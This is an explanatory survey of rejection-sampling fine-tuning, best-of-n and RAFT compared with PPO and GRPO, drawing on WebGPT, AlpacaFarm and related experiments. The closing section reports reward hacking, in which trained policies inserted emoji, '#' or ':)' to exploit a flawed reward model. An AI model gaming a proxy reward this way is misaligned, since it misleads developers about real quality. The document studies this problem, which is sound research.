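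Russo also connects the fixed target to PPO's limit on each update. Conditioning on success gives the exact solution to maximising a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a cap on the average squared relative change in probabilities. PPO's developers choose the limit through $\varepsilon$, whereas here the data determine it. Favouring actions that the old policy rarely took uses up much of the cap, while abandoning actions that it took often uses little.

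The update can be too small when success depends partly on luck. In Russo's example, a policy chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better action from 50% to 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would have given 50.5%. Noisy human ratings could have this effect, but a deterministic verifier doesn't add such noise.

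### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced *expert iteration* for the board game Hex, alternating between search and imitation. A tree search guided by a neural network found better moves than the network alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network guided the next search. The later language-model version replaces the tree search with drawing many answers and filtering them.

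STaR (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the model writes one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and trains on the solutions that reach the correct answer. For problems it fails, the model is given the correct answer in the prompt and writes reasoning that leads to it. Neither kind of solution is an ordinary sample from the policy given only the question, so the link to REINFORCE is looser. The *Iterative Deployment* paper shows that including correct answers from another source adds a second, importance-weighted term to the REINFORCE gradient.

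Three related methods followed in 2023. RAFT, in April, fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. ReST, in August, draws a large set of answers and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, which reduces the amount of sampling needed. ReST-EM, in December, is named after expectation-maximisation and uses 0/1 rewards on mathematics and programming problems. According to *B-STaR* (2024), STaR and ReST-EM sample from the latest policy but, unlike RAFT, restart training from the original model in each round. *BRiTE* (2025) traces much of this family to a variant of expectation-maximisation that uses rejection sampling in its first step.

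The DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024, which also introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO in a common framework. In each method, the gradient is a sum of $\nabla \log \pi$ over tokens, with each term multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". The methods differ in where the answers come from, what scores them and how the score becomes a coefficient. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a verifier, the coefficient is 1 for tokens in correct answers and 0 for the rest. For PPO, it is essentially the advantage. The framework also includes an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model as it trains instead of from the initial model.

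Song and colleagues use the shared form to merge the training stages. Their trainer applies one weighted likelihood loss to pretraining text, worked solutions and the model's own correct answers, and can mix all three in a batch. A correct answer gets a weight of n divided by the number of correct answers to its prompt. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on reasoning puzzles. Mixing the sources gave higher accuracy and a higher probability of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts than running the stages one after another with the same total computation. The model is tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows the equivalence has practical uses.

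### What PPO has that fine-tuning lacks

PPO subtracts a *baseline*, the value model's prediction, from the return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can greatly reduce the noise in its estimate. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, REINFORCE without a baseline gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. With a baseline of 0.9, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The mean squared weight, which largely determines the noise, falls from 0.9 to 0.09. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, a baseline of 0.1 reduces it only from 0.1 to 0.09, so omitting the baseline matters most on easy prompts.

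With a baseline, the model also learns directly from bad answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers suppresses wrong ones only indirectly, because raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others, and the particular mistakes in a batch don't affect the update. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, tested the value of this signal by setting all negative advantages in GRPO to zero. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 19.8% on five English mathematics benchmarks before training. Full GRPO raised this to 25.6%, while the positive-only version lowered it to 17.0%. For two larger models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the positive-only version scored only 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points below full GRPO. All the runs used just 1,800 training problems, so the smallest model's decline is weak evidence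 about large models.

PPO also samples fresh answers after each small set of updates. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) team instead drew all the answers for a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning from the policy at the start of that round. Developers can narrow this gap by sampling more often, without changing the loss. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests drawing new answers after every update, or at least after fewer than five updates, to keep the model from overfitting to one set of outputs.

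Finally, PPO can give each token its own credit, while fine-tuning gives every token of an accepted answer the same weight. If an accepted solution contains an algebra mistake that is later corrected, fine-tuning reinforces the mistake along with the correction. With PPO, a good value model would predict a lower reward after the mistake, which would give the mistaken tokens a negative advantage. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage when only the final answer earns a reward.

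### Rejection as part of the loss

In all the methods above, the decision to keep or discard an answer comes before the gradient computation. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, a paper from April, move a different kind of rejection into the loss itself. Their method, Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization (RGPO), replaces PPO's clipped ratio with a smooth gate between 0 and 1:

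$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(\rho_t)\,A_t\,\big], \qquad g(\rho) = \sigma\big(k(\rho - 1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $k$, usually 5, sets the sharpness. Because the gate depends on the current policy, the gradient passes through it. Each token's contribution to the policy gradient then has the weight $\rho\,g'(\rho)$. This is 1.25 when the token's probability has not changed since sampling, 0.18 when it has halved and 0.07 when it has doubled.

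RGPO's gate rejects stale data rather than bad answers, because it depends on the probability ratio and not on the reward. A terrible answer from the current policy passes the gate, and its negative advantage then makes it less probable. Bounding the weights keeps the variance of the gradient finite but introduces some bias. If a token with a negative advantage has doubled in probability, PPO applies the correction at full strength, whereas RGPO's gate almost removes it. RGPO relies on a separate KL penalty to keep the policy from moving that far.

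Sun and colleagues tested RGPO on four simulated robotics tasks, where it clearly beat PPO's average return on two and matched it on the others. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three random seeds per method. The average reward was 0.243 for RGPO, 0.236 for GRPO and 0.211 for PPO, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.06, so the differences could be chance. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.36 nats for RGPO, 0.43 for PPO and 0.78 for GRPO, but the GRPO runs had no penalty for moving away from it. They did not compare RGPO with RAFT or any other form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

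## What did WebGPT find, and do later comparisons agree?

The claim that rejection sampling outperforms PPO goes back to WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question-answering system of 2021. Human judges preferred its best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for its PPO answers. In later experiments, best-of-n was also hard to beat when the developer had enough compute to generate many answers per question, but these experiments provide little evidence that PPO is the weaker method. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 comparison on everyday instructions, a single PPO answer did better than the best of 1,024 sampled answers.

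### The 2021 experiment

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to answer questions using a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step the model read a summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, then issued one command, such as to search Bing, click a link or quote a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the passages it had quoted.

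Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they used the browser themselves, and about 21,500 comparisons between two model answers. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced the imitation model. The team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

PPO and best-of-n both started from the imitation model and used the same reward model. PPO's reward was the reward model's score at the end of each session, minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. The team stopped the 175-billion-parameter run after 18 iterations, when the policy's KL divergence from the imitation model was about 12 nats. Best-of-n ran the whole browsing and answering process 4, 16 or 64 times and returned the highest-scoring answer.

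Both the 68% and the 58% are measured against the imitation model. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that the best-of-64 answer would beat the PPO answer about 61% of the time. Best-of-64 also drifted much less, by at most 3.2 nats. The best of 64 answers outscores a fresh one on the reward model 98.5% of the time, so much of the gain in score did not show up in human preferences. Part of the gap between 98.5% and 68% is noise in the human judgements, since two labelers agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

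### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation Nakano and colleagues offer is that best-of-64 uses more computation. It runs 64 browsing sessions per question, while the PPO model runs one, and extra attempts may help regardless of the training method.

WebGPT also points out that the web is unpredictable, so a model cannot know whether a page will be useful before clicking on it. With 64 attempts, the system visits many more pages and the reward model judges the results in hindsight, whereas the PPO model has to commit to one path. A chatbot that answers from memory would not get this benefit. Even in WebGPT it may not have been the main factor, because the team found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward-model scores than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps.

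A third possibility is that the reward model scored PPO's answers less reliably than best-of-n's. Its training data came mostly from imitation and best-of-n policies. Best-of-n returns answers that the imitation model wrote, so the reward model was trained on many like them, whereas PPO can move the policy towards less familiar answers. This would be a flaw in the data rather than in PPO, and developers could reduce it by collecting comparisons of PPO answers and retraining the reward model.

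Finally, PPO needs more hyperparameter tuning than best-of-n. The WebGPT team found that the step size was the most important setting, and they used human judges sparingly for tuning because their ratings were noisy and expensive. Best-of-n requires choosing n and the sampling temperature (0.8 in WebGPT, also tuned with human ratings), but changing either requires no new training run.

Using one reward model for both methods may favour best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n needs only the ranking, whereas PPO can be affected by how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank all answers correctly but score them so closely that PPO's KL penalty outweighs the differences.

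### Sixty-four answers against one

WebGPT's headline comparison gives best-of-n 64 times as many attempts as PPO, but the paper also includes comparisons with equal numbers of attempts. The PPO model beat the imitation model when each gave one answer, and the two were about even when best-of-n was applied to both. PPO was therefore never clearly worse at equal inference compute, and Nakano and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps when inference compute is limited.

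The WebGPT team tuned the imitation baseline's number of training epochs and sampling temperature, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and PPO. An untuned baseline would have made PPO look considerably better than it was.

WebGPT tested only best-of-n sampling and did not train a model on the selected answers. The 68% result is therefore not evidence for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although papers on that method often cite it.

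To decide how many answers to draw, the team asked whether a given amount of computation was better used on a larger model or on more samples. They found that some rejection sampling was worthwhile, "but not too much". The efficient choices were best-of-4 for the smallest model, best-of-16 for the middle one and best-of-64 for the largest. Measured as parameters times samples, the largest system needs roughly 3,700 times as much computation per question as the smallest. The comparison did not include PPO, so "efficient" means efficient among imitation models with rejection sampling.

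The team estimated the quality of best-of-n with a second, "validation" reward model trained on separate comparisons, because the score that selects an answer tends to overstate its quality. Drawing n new answers for every estimate would have been wasteful. They instead drew $N$ answers once, sorted them by the original reward model's score into $S_1, \dots, S_N$, and computed

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i).$$

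The fraction is the probability that $S_i$ is the top answer in a random subset of size n. With the four answers about the sky and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. A is the top answer in three, C in two and B in one, so their validation scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and D's score gets a weight of zero. The estimate predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues limit their claim that the validation model is reliable to policies that PPO had not optimised, which is consistent with their suspicion that PPO exploited the reward model more than rejection sampling did.

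### Does PPO add anything to best-of-n?

In WebGPT, applying best-of-n to the PPO model gave little benefit over applying it to the imitation model, and the final systems did not use PPO. Nakano and colleagues suggest that both methods optimise against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, and that PPO makes the policy's answers less varied.

A made-up example shows how the loss of variety can cancel PPO's gain. Suppose the imitation model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that PPO raises the mean to 1 but halves the standard deviation. With one answer from each model, PPO's expected score is 1 point higher. If we draw 16 answers from each and keep the best, the expected scores are 1.77 for the imitation model and 1.88 for PPO. With 64 answers, the imitation model is ahead, 2.34 to 2.17.

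*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) repeats WebGPT's test most closely. It fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. The resulting model, GopherCite, did not browse; software sent the question to Google and gave GopherCite the results. The reinforcement learning used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a relative of PPO without the clipping, again with a KL penalty. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both criteria, for short factual questions from NaturalQuestions and for ELI5.

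| System | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

In GopherCite, as in WebGPT, selection alone added more than reinforcement learning alone. On NaturalQuestions, the supervised model with selection did best, but on ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, combining selection with reinforcement learning did best at every number of candidates tested. Neither difference is reliable, because the comparisons used only 115 and 121 questions and the 90% intervals were about ±6 to ±8 points. The GopherCite paper attributes the NaturalQuestions result partly to lost variety and partly to a training mix that favoured ELI5 during reinforcement learning.

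Nakano and colleagues proposed remedying the weak combination by changing the reinforcement learning objective to optimise the result of best-of-n. Ordinary PPO raises the average score, but best-of-n depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. Several groups have since followed this idea. *InfAlign* (2024) transforms the rewards before training to suit the later selection step, and reports a 3–8% better trade-off between win rate and drift than existing methods. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains directly for the expected highest score among k answers.

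The obvious difficulty is cost, because measuring the best of N answers during training seems to require N answers to every prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, avoid this by extrapolation. They draw a much smaller number of answers, keep the top-scoring share, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores in that share. Assuming that the upper tail follows a normal distribution, the expected best of N is approximately

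$$V_N \approx \mu + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ grows with N. The training signal thus rewards a wide upper tail as well as a high one. On instruction-following tasks, models trained this way did better under best-of-N than models trained with GRPO, across several language models and reward models. WebGPT's disappointing combination may therefore owe something to its objective, which optimised PPO for a single answer and then used the model to produce many.

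### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared PPO with both uses of rejection sampling on single-turn instructions such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions, collected preferences between pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on these preferences.

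They ran the main methods twice, once with preferences from crowdworkers and once with preferences from 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt to an OpenAI model. To imitate human inconsistency, they randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated training preferences. Human or simulated judges then compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO.

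Expert iteration in AlpacaFarm means one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which worked best when the model was trained on the best of 16 answers. Quark sorts the model's answers into bins by reward and trains on the top bin, with a KL penalty, over many rounds.

| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback | Win rate, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
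| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under two percentage points. PPO's lead over best-of-n under simulated feedback could easily be chance, but its 4.4-point lead with human judges is less likely to be. More samples would not have changed the order, because best-of-n performed best at around n = 16, the setting at which it won 51% of human comparisons.

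With human judges, expert iteration scored five points below best-of-n, the sampling method it imitates, and only 1.4 points above the starting model, which is well within the noise. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a model does not easily acquire the benefit of best-of-n by training on its outputs, and that this may be why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful. However, this is a limited test because it used only one round of expert iteration, and methods such as RAFT repeat the cycle.

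These results weaken one of the explanations for WebGPT's result. AlpacaFarm's reward model learned entirely from pairs written by the starting model, which is also the model that best-of-n samples from. This should have favoured best-of-n, but PPO still did better. PPO's advantage depended on when training stopped, because its performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 training steps and then declined.

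Noise in the feedback affected the ranking. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the 13 annotators with a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1024 appeared much better than PPO, which is the opposite of the result with people. A reward model can learn a consistent annotator's preferences more easily, so picking the highest-scoring of a thousand answers does less harm. But this can't account for WebGPT's result, because WebGPT's labelers were far from consistent.

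Answer length also complicates the comparison. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and every method that used the reward model successfully also made answers longer. Answers averaged 278 characters from the starting model, 565 from best-of-16 and 683 from the best PPO model. Length probably does not explain all of PPO's lead, because best-of-128 answers were as long as PPO's and no version of best-of-n scored above 51%.

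### Counting the samples

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 focus more on the number of samples. They generally use GRPO or similar algorithms instead of PPO, and often a verifier instead of a learned reward model.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model and its reinforcement-learned version equal numbers of attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. They compared the models under 24 sampling settings using pass@k, which equals best-of-n accuracy when a verifier can recognise the right answer. With one, two or four attempts, the reinforcement-learned model led under all 24 settings. The original model matched or beat it under two settings with eight attempts, and under 13 settings with 16 attempts. The researchers interpret most of the gain from reinforcement learning as more efficient sampling of solutions that the original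 model could already find.

On other tasks, the crossing point can require far more samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to write programs that draw pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the best-of-n score at every n tested, though the gain shrank as n grew. By extending the trend lines, the study estimates that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones, compared with 100 to 1,000 in earlier work on mathematics. An extrapolation this long can indicate only the order of magnitude, but no developer could draw that many answers per prompt.

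Extra computation when a model is used can also help without a reward model. *Power sampling* draws from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, which makes likely answers even likelier. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), it nearly matches GRPO's single-answer accuracy on mathematics, the task used for GRPO training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found a much larger gap. For one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark was 76.0% with ordinary sampling, 78.5% with power sampling and 89.3% after reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that power sampling still improves a GRPO-trained model, but by less than it improves models without reinforcement learning.

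*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by a form of GRPO. The 398 test prompts asked for particular objects, colours, counts and positions. For each prompt, a separate vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original model. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. By that measure, best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. Human judges found smaller gaps, of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two rounds. Best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model except on the fifth of the prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another.

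Unlike in WebGPT, combining reinforcement learning with best-of-16 selection worked well. Selecting the best of 16 images from the trained model raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%, 19 points above best-of-16 without reinforcement learning. Images may differ from text in this respect. The model that selected the images was also different from the reward used in training, so the two steps did not share the same errors.

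Best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image from the trained model. But training took an estimated 2,000 GPU-hours, so Bhatnagar finds that best-of-16 uses less compute overall for a service with fewer than about 267,000 prompts, and it still provides most of the improvement.

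## How does RAFT train on the best answers, and did it beat PPO?

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) draws several answers to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones and repeats the cycle with the updated model. AlpacaFarm's expert iteration stopped after one round and gained little. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO, and human judges preferred its answers. But its lead over one of the two PPO settings that the judges saw was small, and the PPO runs had disadvantages that RAFT did not.

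### One round of RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, start from a supervised fine-tuned model and a reward model. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Let the current model write n answers to each prompt.
3. Score all the answers with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the chosen answers with the ordinary supervised loss.

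The next round starts from the updated model and a new batch. In the main experiment, a batch had 2,048 prompts, so a round with n = 32 generated 65,536 answers and made two training passes over 2,048 of them. RAFT does not train on the other 63,488, whereas RRHF, a method from the same month, uses the ranking of all the answers.

Repeating the process lets the model move much further than best-of-n sampling with the same n. One round of best-of-32 can shift the distribution by at most 2.5 nats, but three perfect rounds would match best-of-32,768. Real rounds fall short and eventually stop helping. In an early version of the experiment, the rewards of the trained model and its best-of-n answers rose together and then levelled off.

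Because RAFT separates sampling from training, developers can mix in answers from people or from a stronger model. Dong and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the highest-scoring answers across the whole batch. It needs fewer samples, but they mainly keep the best-scoring answer to each prompt because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

### What the settings do

Batch size, one of RAFT's four main settings, determines how often the model generates new answers. A larger batch gives each round more varied data, but the last gradient steps of the round train on answers from an older version of the model.

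The number of answers sampled per prompt, n, determines how selective the method is. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 8 answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above it. Sampling four times as many answers therefore increases the improvement per round by about 45%. n can also vary by prompt. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), a follow-up on reasoning problems, allocates the sampling budget dynamically and reports that this also improves PPO and GRPO.

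A higher sampling temperature produces more varied answers for the reward model to rank, but it can also lower their average quality.

The last setting is an optional KL penalty. RAFT subtracts $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ from each score before ranking the answers. For the question about the sky, answers A and C scored 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the current policy's log-probability is 6 nats above the reference policy's for A, but only 1 nat above for C. With $\beta = 0.05$, A's score falls to 0.40 and C's to 0.45, so RAFT trains on C instead.

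This penalty is weaker than the one in PPO. It can change which answer is selected, but the model then trains on that answer with full weight, however far it has drifted from the reference model. In PPO, a large penalty can make an answer's advantage negative, so training makes that answer less likely.

The learning rate also matters, although Dong and colleagues do not count it among the four. In an early experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone. RAFT balanced reward and fluency better than PPO with a small learning rate, but worse than PPO with a rate of $10^{-5}$.

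### The test on dialogue

The main language experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains about 112,000 training conversations, each with two replies and a human judgement of which is better. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the preferred reply in 75.8% of validation pairs. A 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 81.7%. RAFT could have used the larger one, since RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time.

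With n = 32, RAFT reached an average reward of 2.294, compared with 2.077 for PPO. The two models were almost equally fluent, judging by their *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a reference text, here the dataset's preferred replies. RAFT's perplexity was 4.031 and PPO's was 4.156, which correspond to typical probabilities of 24.8% and 24.1% per token.

The reward difference of 0.22 is also modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 55% of the time. Seven human judges compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

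| RAFT compared with | RAFT better | PPO better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PPO setting | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| Another PPO setting | 44 | 32 | 24 |

The first result is far too lopsided to be chance, but the second could be, since a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally good. Changing the PPO setting therefore affected the result more than choosing between RAFT and the stronger PPO model did.

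Answer length may also have helped RAFT. In an early version of the experiment, its answers were about a quarter longer than PPO's, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had tended to prefer longer answers.

RAFT's training runs took 5 to 7 hours and PPO's took 8.7, even though RAFT generated up to 32 answers per prompt. Generating an answer requires no gradients, and RAFT computes gradients only for the best answers. In the early version of the experiment, each GPU could also process eight RAFT examples at once but only three PPO examples. The gap was much wider for images. When Dong and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce good pictures at a low resolution, RAFT took 8.4 minutes on one GPU, while DDPO, a policy-gradient method for such models, took 415 minutes.

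### How strong was the PPO baseline?

Dong and colleagues updated all of the model's weights when training with RAFT, but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for PPO to save memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The main experiment therefore compares methods that differ both in their algorithm and in how much of the model they can change.

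PPO can perform as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on AlpacaFarm's data with PPO and LoRA, changing only 0.2% of the parameters. Their model won 47.5% of comparisons with Davinci003, while AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned PPO model won 46.7%. However, leaving the factor that scales the LoRA correction at its default value lowered the win rate by about six points.

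*LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even with the smallest possible matrices. LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention layers, as was common in earlier work. Its best learning rate was about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

That last finding raises a doubt about the PPO runs in the RAFT paper. Dong and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and chose the larger, which was half the rate they used for RAFT. A higher rate might have worked better, although PPO and RAFT may not have the same best rate under full fine-tuning. They also tried three KL coefficients and either one or four passes over each batch. This is a small search, given that the WebGPT team had found step size to be PPO's most important setting.

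The early version of the experiment includes a RAFT run with LoRA, which separates the effect of LoRA from that of the algorithm. Its scores are not comparable with the later ones because it used a weaker reward model.

| Method | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, all weights | 3.458 | 3.13 |
| RAFT, LoRA | 3.444 | 3.16 |
| PPO, LoRA | 3.448 | 3.83 |

The three rewards are the same within their margins of error, so LoRA didn't measurably lower RAFT's reward, and PPO raised the reward as much as RAFT did. RAFT had better perplexity, but PPO ran with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, which barely penalized drift from the reference policy. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

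RAFT's lead in the final experiment also depended on n, the number of answers it sampled per prompt. With n = 8, its reward was 2.143, no higher than the roughly 2.16 of the best PPO run. PPO drew only one answer per prompt. RAFT led only when n was much larger, so its lead seems to come as much from extra sampling as from the training rule.

The experiments limited answers to 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so they provide little evidence about long answers. PPO's ability to credit each token separately might matter more for those. Longer answers would also let both methods exploit a reward model more if it scores longer answers higher.

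An independent test by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, also favoured RAFT. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on the same dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, then used GPT-4 to measure the models' win rates against the datasets' reference answers.

| Task and starting model | RAFT, n = 4 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia | 73.2% | 67.6% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 42.1% | 29.2% |
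| Dialogue, Llama | 63.3% | 32.0% |

The large gap in the last row overstates the benefit of selection, because PPO did much worse than a simpler version of itself. A plain policy gradient, without PPO's clipping or its blended advantage estimates, won 52.3% from the same starting model. PPO's answers in the Llama dialogue experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT, which suggests that PPO had learned to give very short replies. RAFT's 5.6-point lead on summaries is probably a better estimate of the benefit. On reasoning problems scored by a verifier, Xiong and colleagues later found RAFT competitive with both PPO and GRPO.

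### Is RAFT more robust to a noisy reward?

Dong and colleagues claim that RAFT is more stable than PPO, partly because it uses only the ranking of the answers and so ignores the scale of the scores. For PPO, doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient. Developers therefore often shift, rescale or clip the reward before running PPO. (RAFT with the optional KL penalty loses part of this advantage, because a change in scale alters the balance between score and penalty.)

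The scale of reward scores matters in practice because reward models are poorly calibrated. When the 3-billion-parameter reward model's scores strongly favored one of two replies, people preferred that reply less often than the scores implied. Such errors don't affect RAFT as long as the scores rank the replies in the correct order.

To test robustness, the team added random noise to the rewards during training and tracked the true, noise-free reward. They tried three kinds of noise:

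- noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every score;
- for a random fifth of the prompts, similar noise plus a shift between −0.75 and 1 shared by all answers to the prompt;
- for a random fifth of the answers, similar noise plus a separate shift for each answer.

PPO learned much more slowly with noise and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with n = 32 changed little. The shared shift cannot affect RAFT because it changes the rewards of all candidates for a prompt by the same amount.

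A short calculation shows why the remaining noise does so little harm at this n. Suppose the true scores of the candidates are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the noise has standard deviation $\tau$. If $e_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected true score exceeds the average by

$$e_n \, \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

If the noise is as large as the true spread, the gain falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For n = 32 and $s = 1$, it drops from 2.07 to 1.46, slightly more than best-of-8 gains without noise. RAFT then sometimes trains on the second- or fifth-best answer, which is still far above average.

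The result for PPO is harder to interpret. The noise did not depend on an answer's content, so it cancels out of the policy gradient over enough samples. But it makes each step less reliable and the value model harder to train, which explains the slower learning. In this test, the team also ran PPO without shifting the rewards to start near zero, although they report that the shift usually makes PPO training more stable. PPO may have been unusually fragile before they added noise.

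Ahmadian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about RAFT's robustness, but they compared it with a different algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO trains on all n answers and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's with noise of standard deviation 3 or 5. They report no such contrast at a standard deviation of 1, the level in the RAFT paper.

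The two sets of results are consistent because RAFT is robust to moderate noise if n is large, but less robust if the noise obscures the ranking. By the formula above, noise five times as large as the true spread cuts RAFT's gain per round to a fifth, because the winner is then close to a random pick. The same noise makes RLOO's updates erratic but does not shrink them on average.

Ahmadian and colleagues also found that RAFT performed badly under strong KL penalties. With n = 2 and coefficients from 0.25 to 1, it reached a lower reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference policy. One would expect this, because the penalty affects only which answer is chosen for training.

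An early experiment by Dong and colleagues gives further evidence that PPO is unstable. Some PPO runs collapsed midway, repeating the same string or refusing to reply. The team restarted those runs and averaged PPO's results over three successful ones, so its published scores leave out the failures. RAFT converged in every run with its chosen settings.

Random noise is a fairly gentle test of robustness, since it is as likely to raise the score of a good answer as a bad one. The errors of a learned reward model are often systematic, and when they are, selection repeatedly picks the same kind of bad answer.

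### Emoji, "#" and a proxy reward

Early in RAFT training, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji or "#", and the policy soon began inserting them at random places. The team noticed the problem because the diversity of the filtered answers dropped quickly. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers before fine-tuning and continued training. In the early experiment, the policy trained with PPO similarly raised its score by repeating ":)".

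RAFT's advantage here is that developers can inspect and edit the answers before the model trains on them. PPO links sampling and updating tightly, which makes this harder, though developers can still change the reward. In either case, someone has to notice the exploit first. Emoji are easy to spot, but a diversity statistic would not reveal a confident false statement that the reward model scores highly. When RAFT's developers announced the method on the forum LessWrong, in *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, a commenter objected that it seemed no less vulnerable to reward-model errors and that nothing limited how severe these could be.

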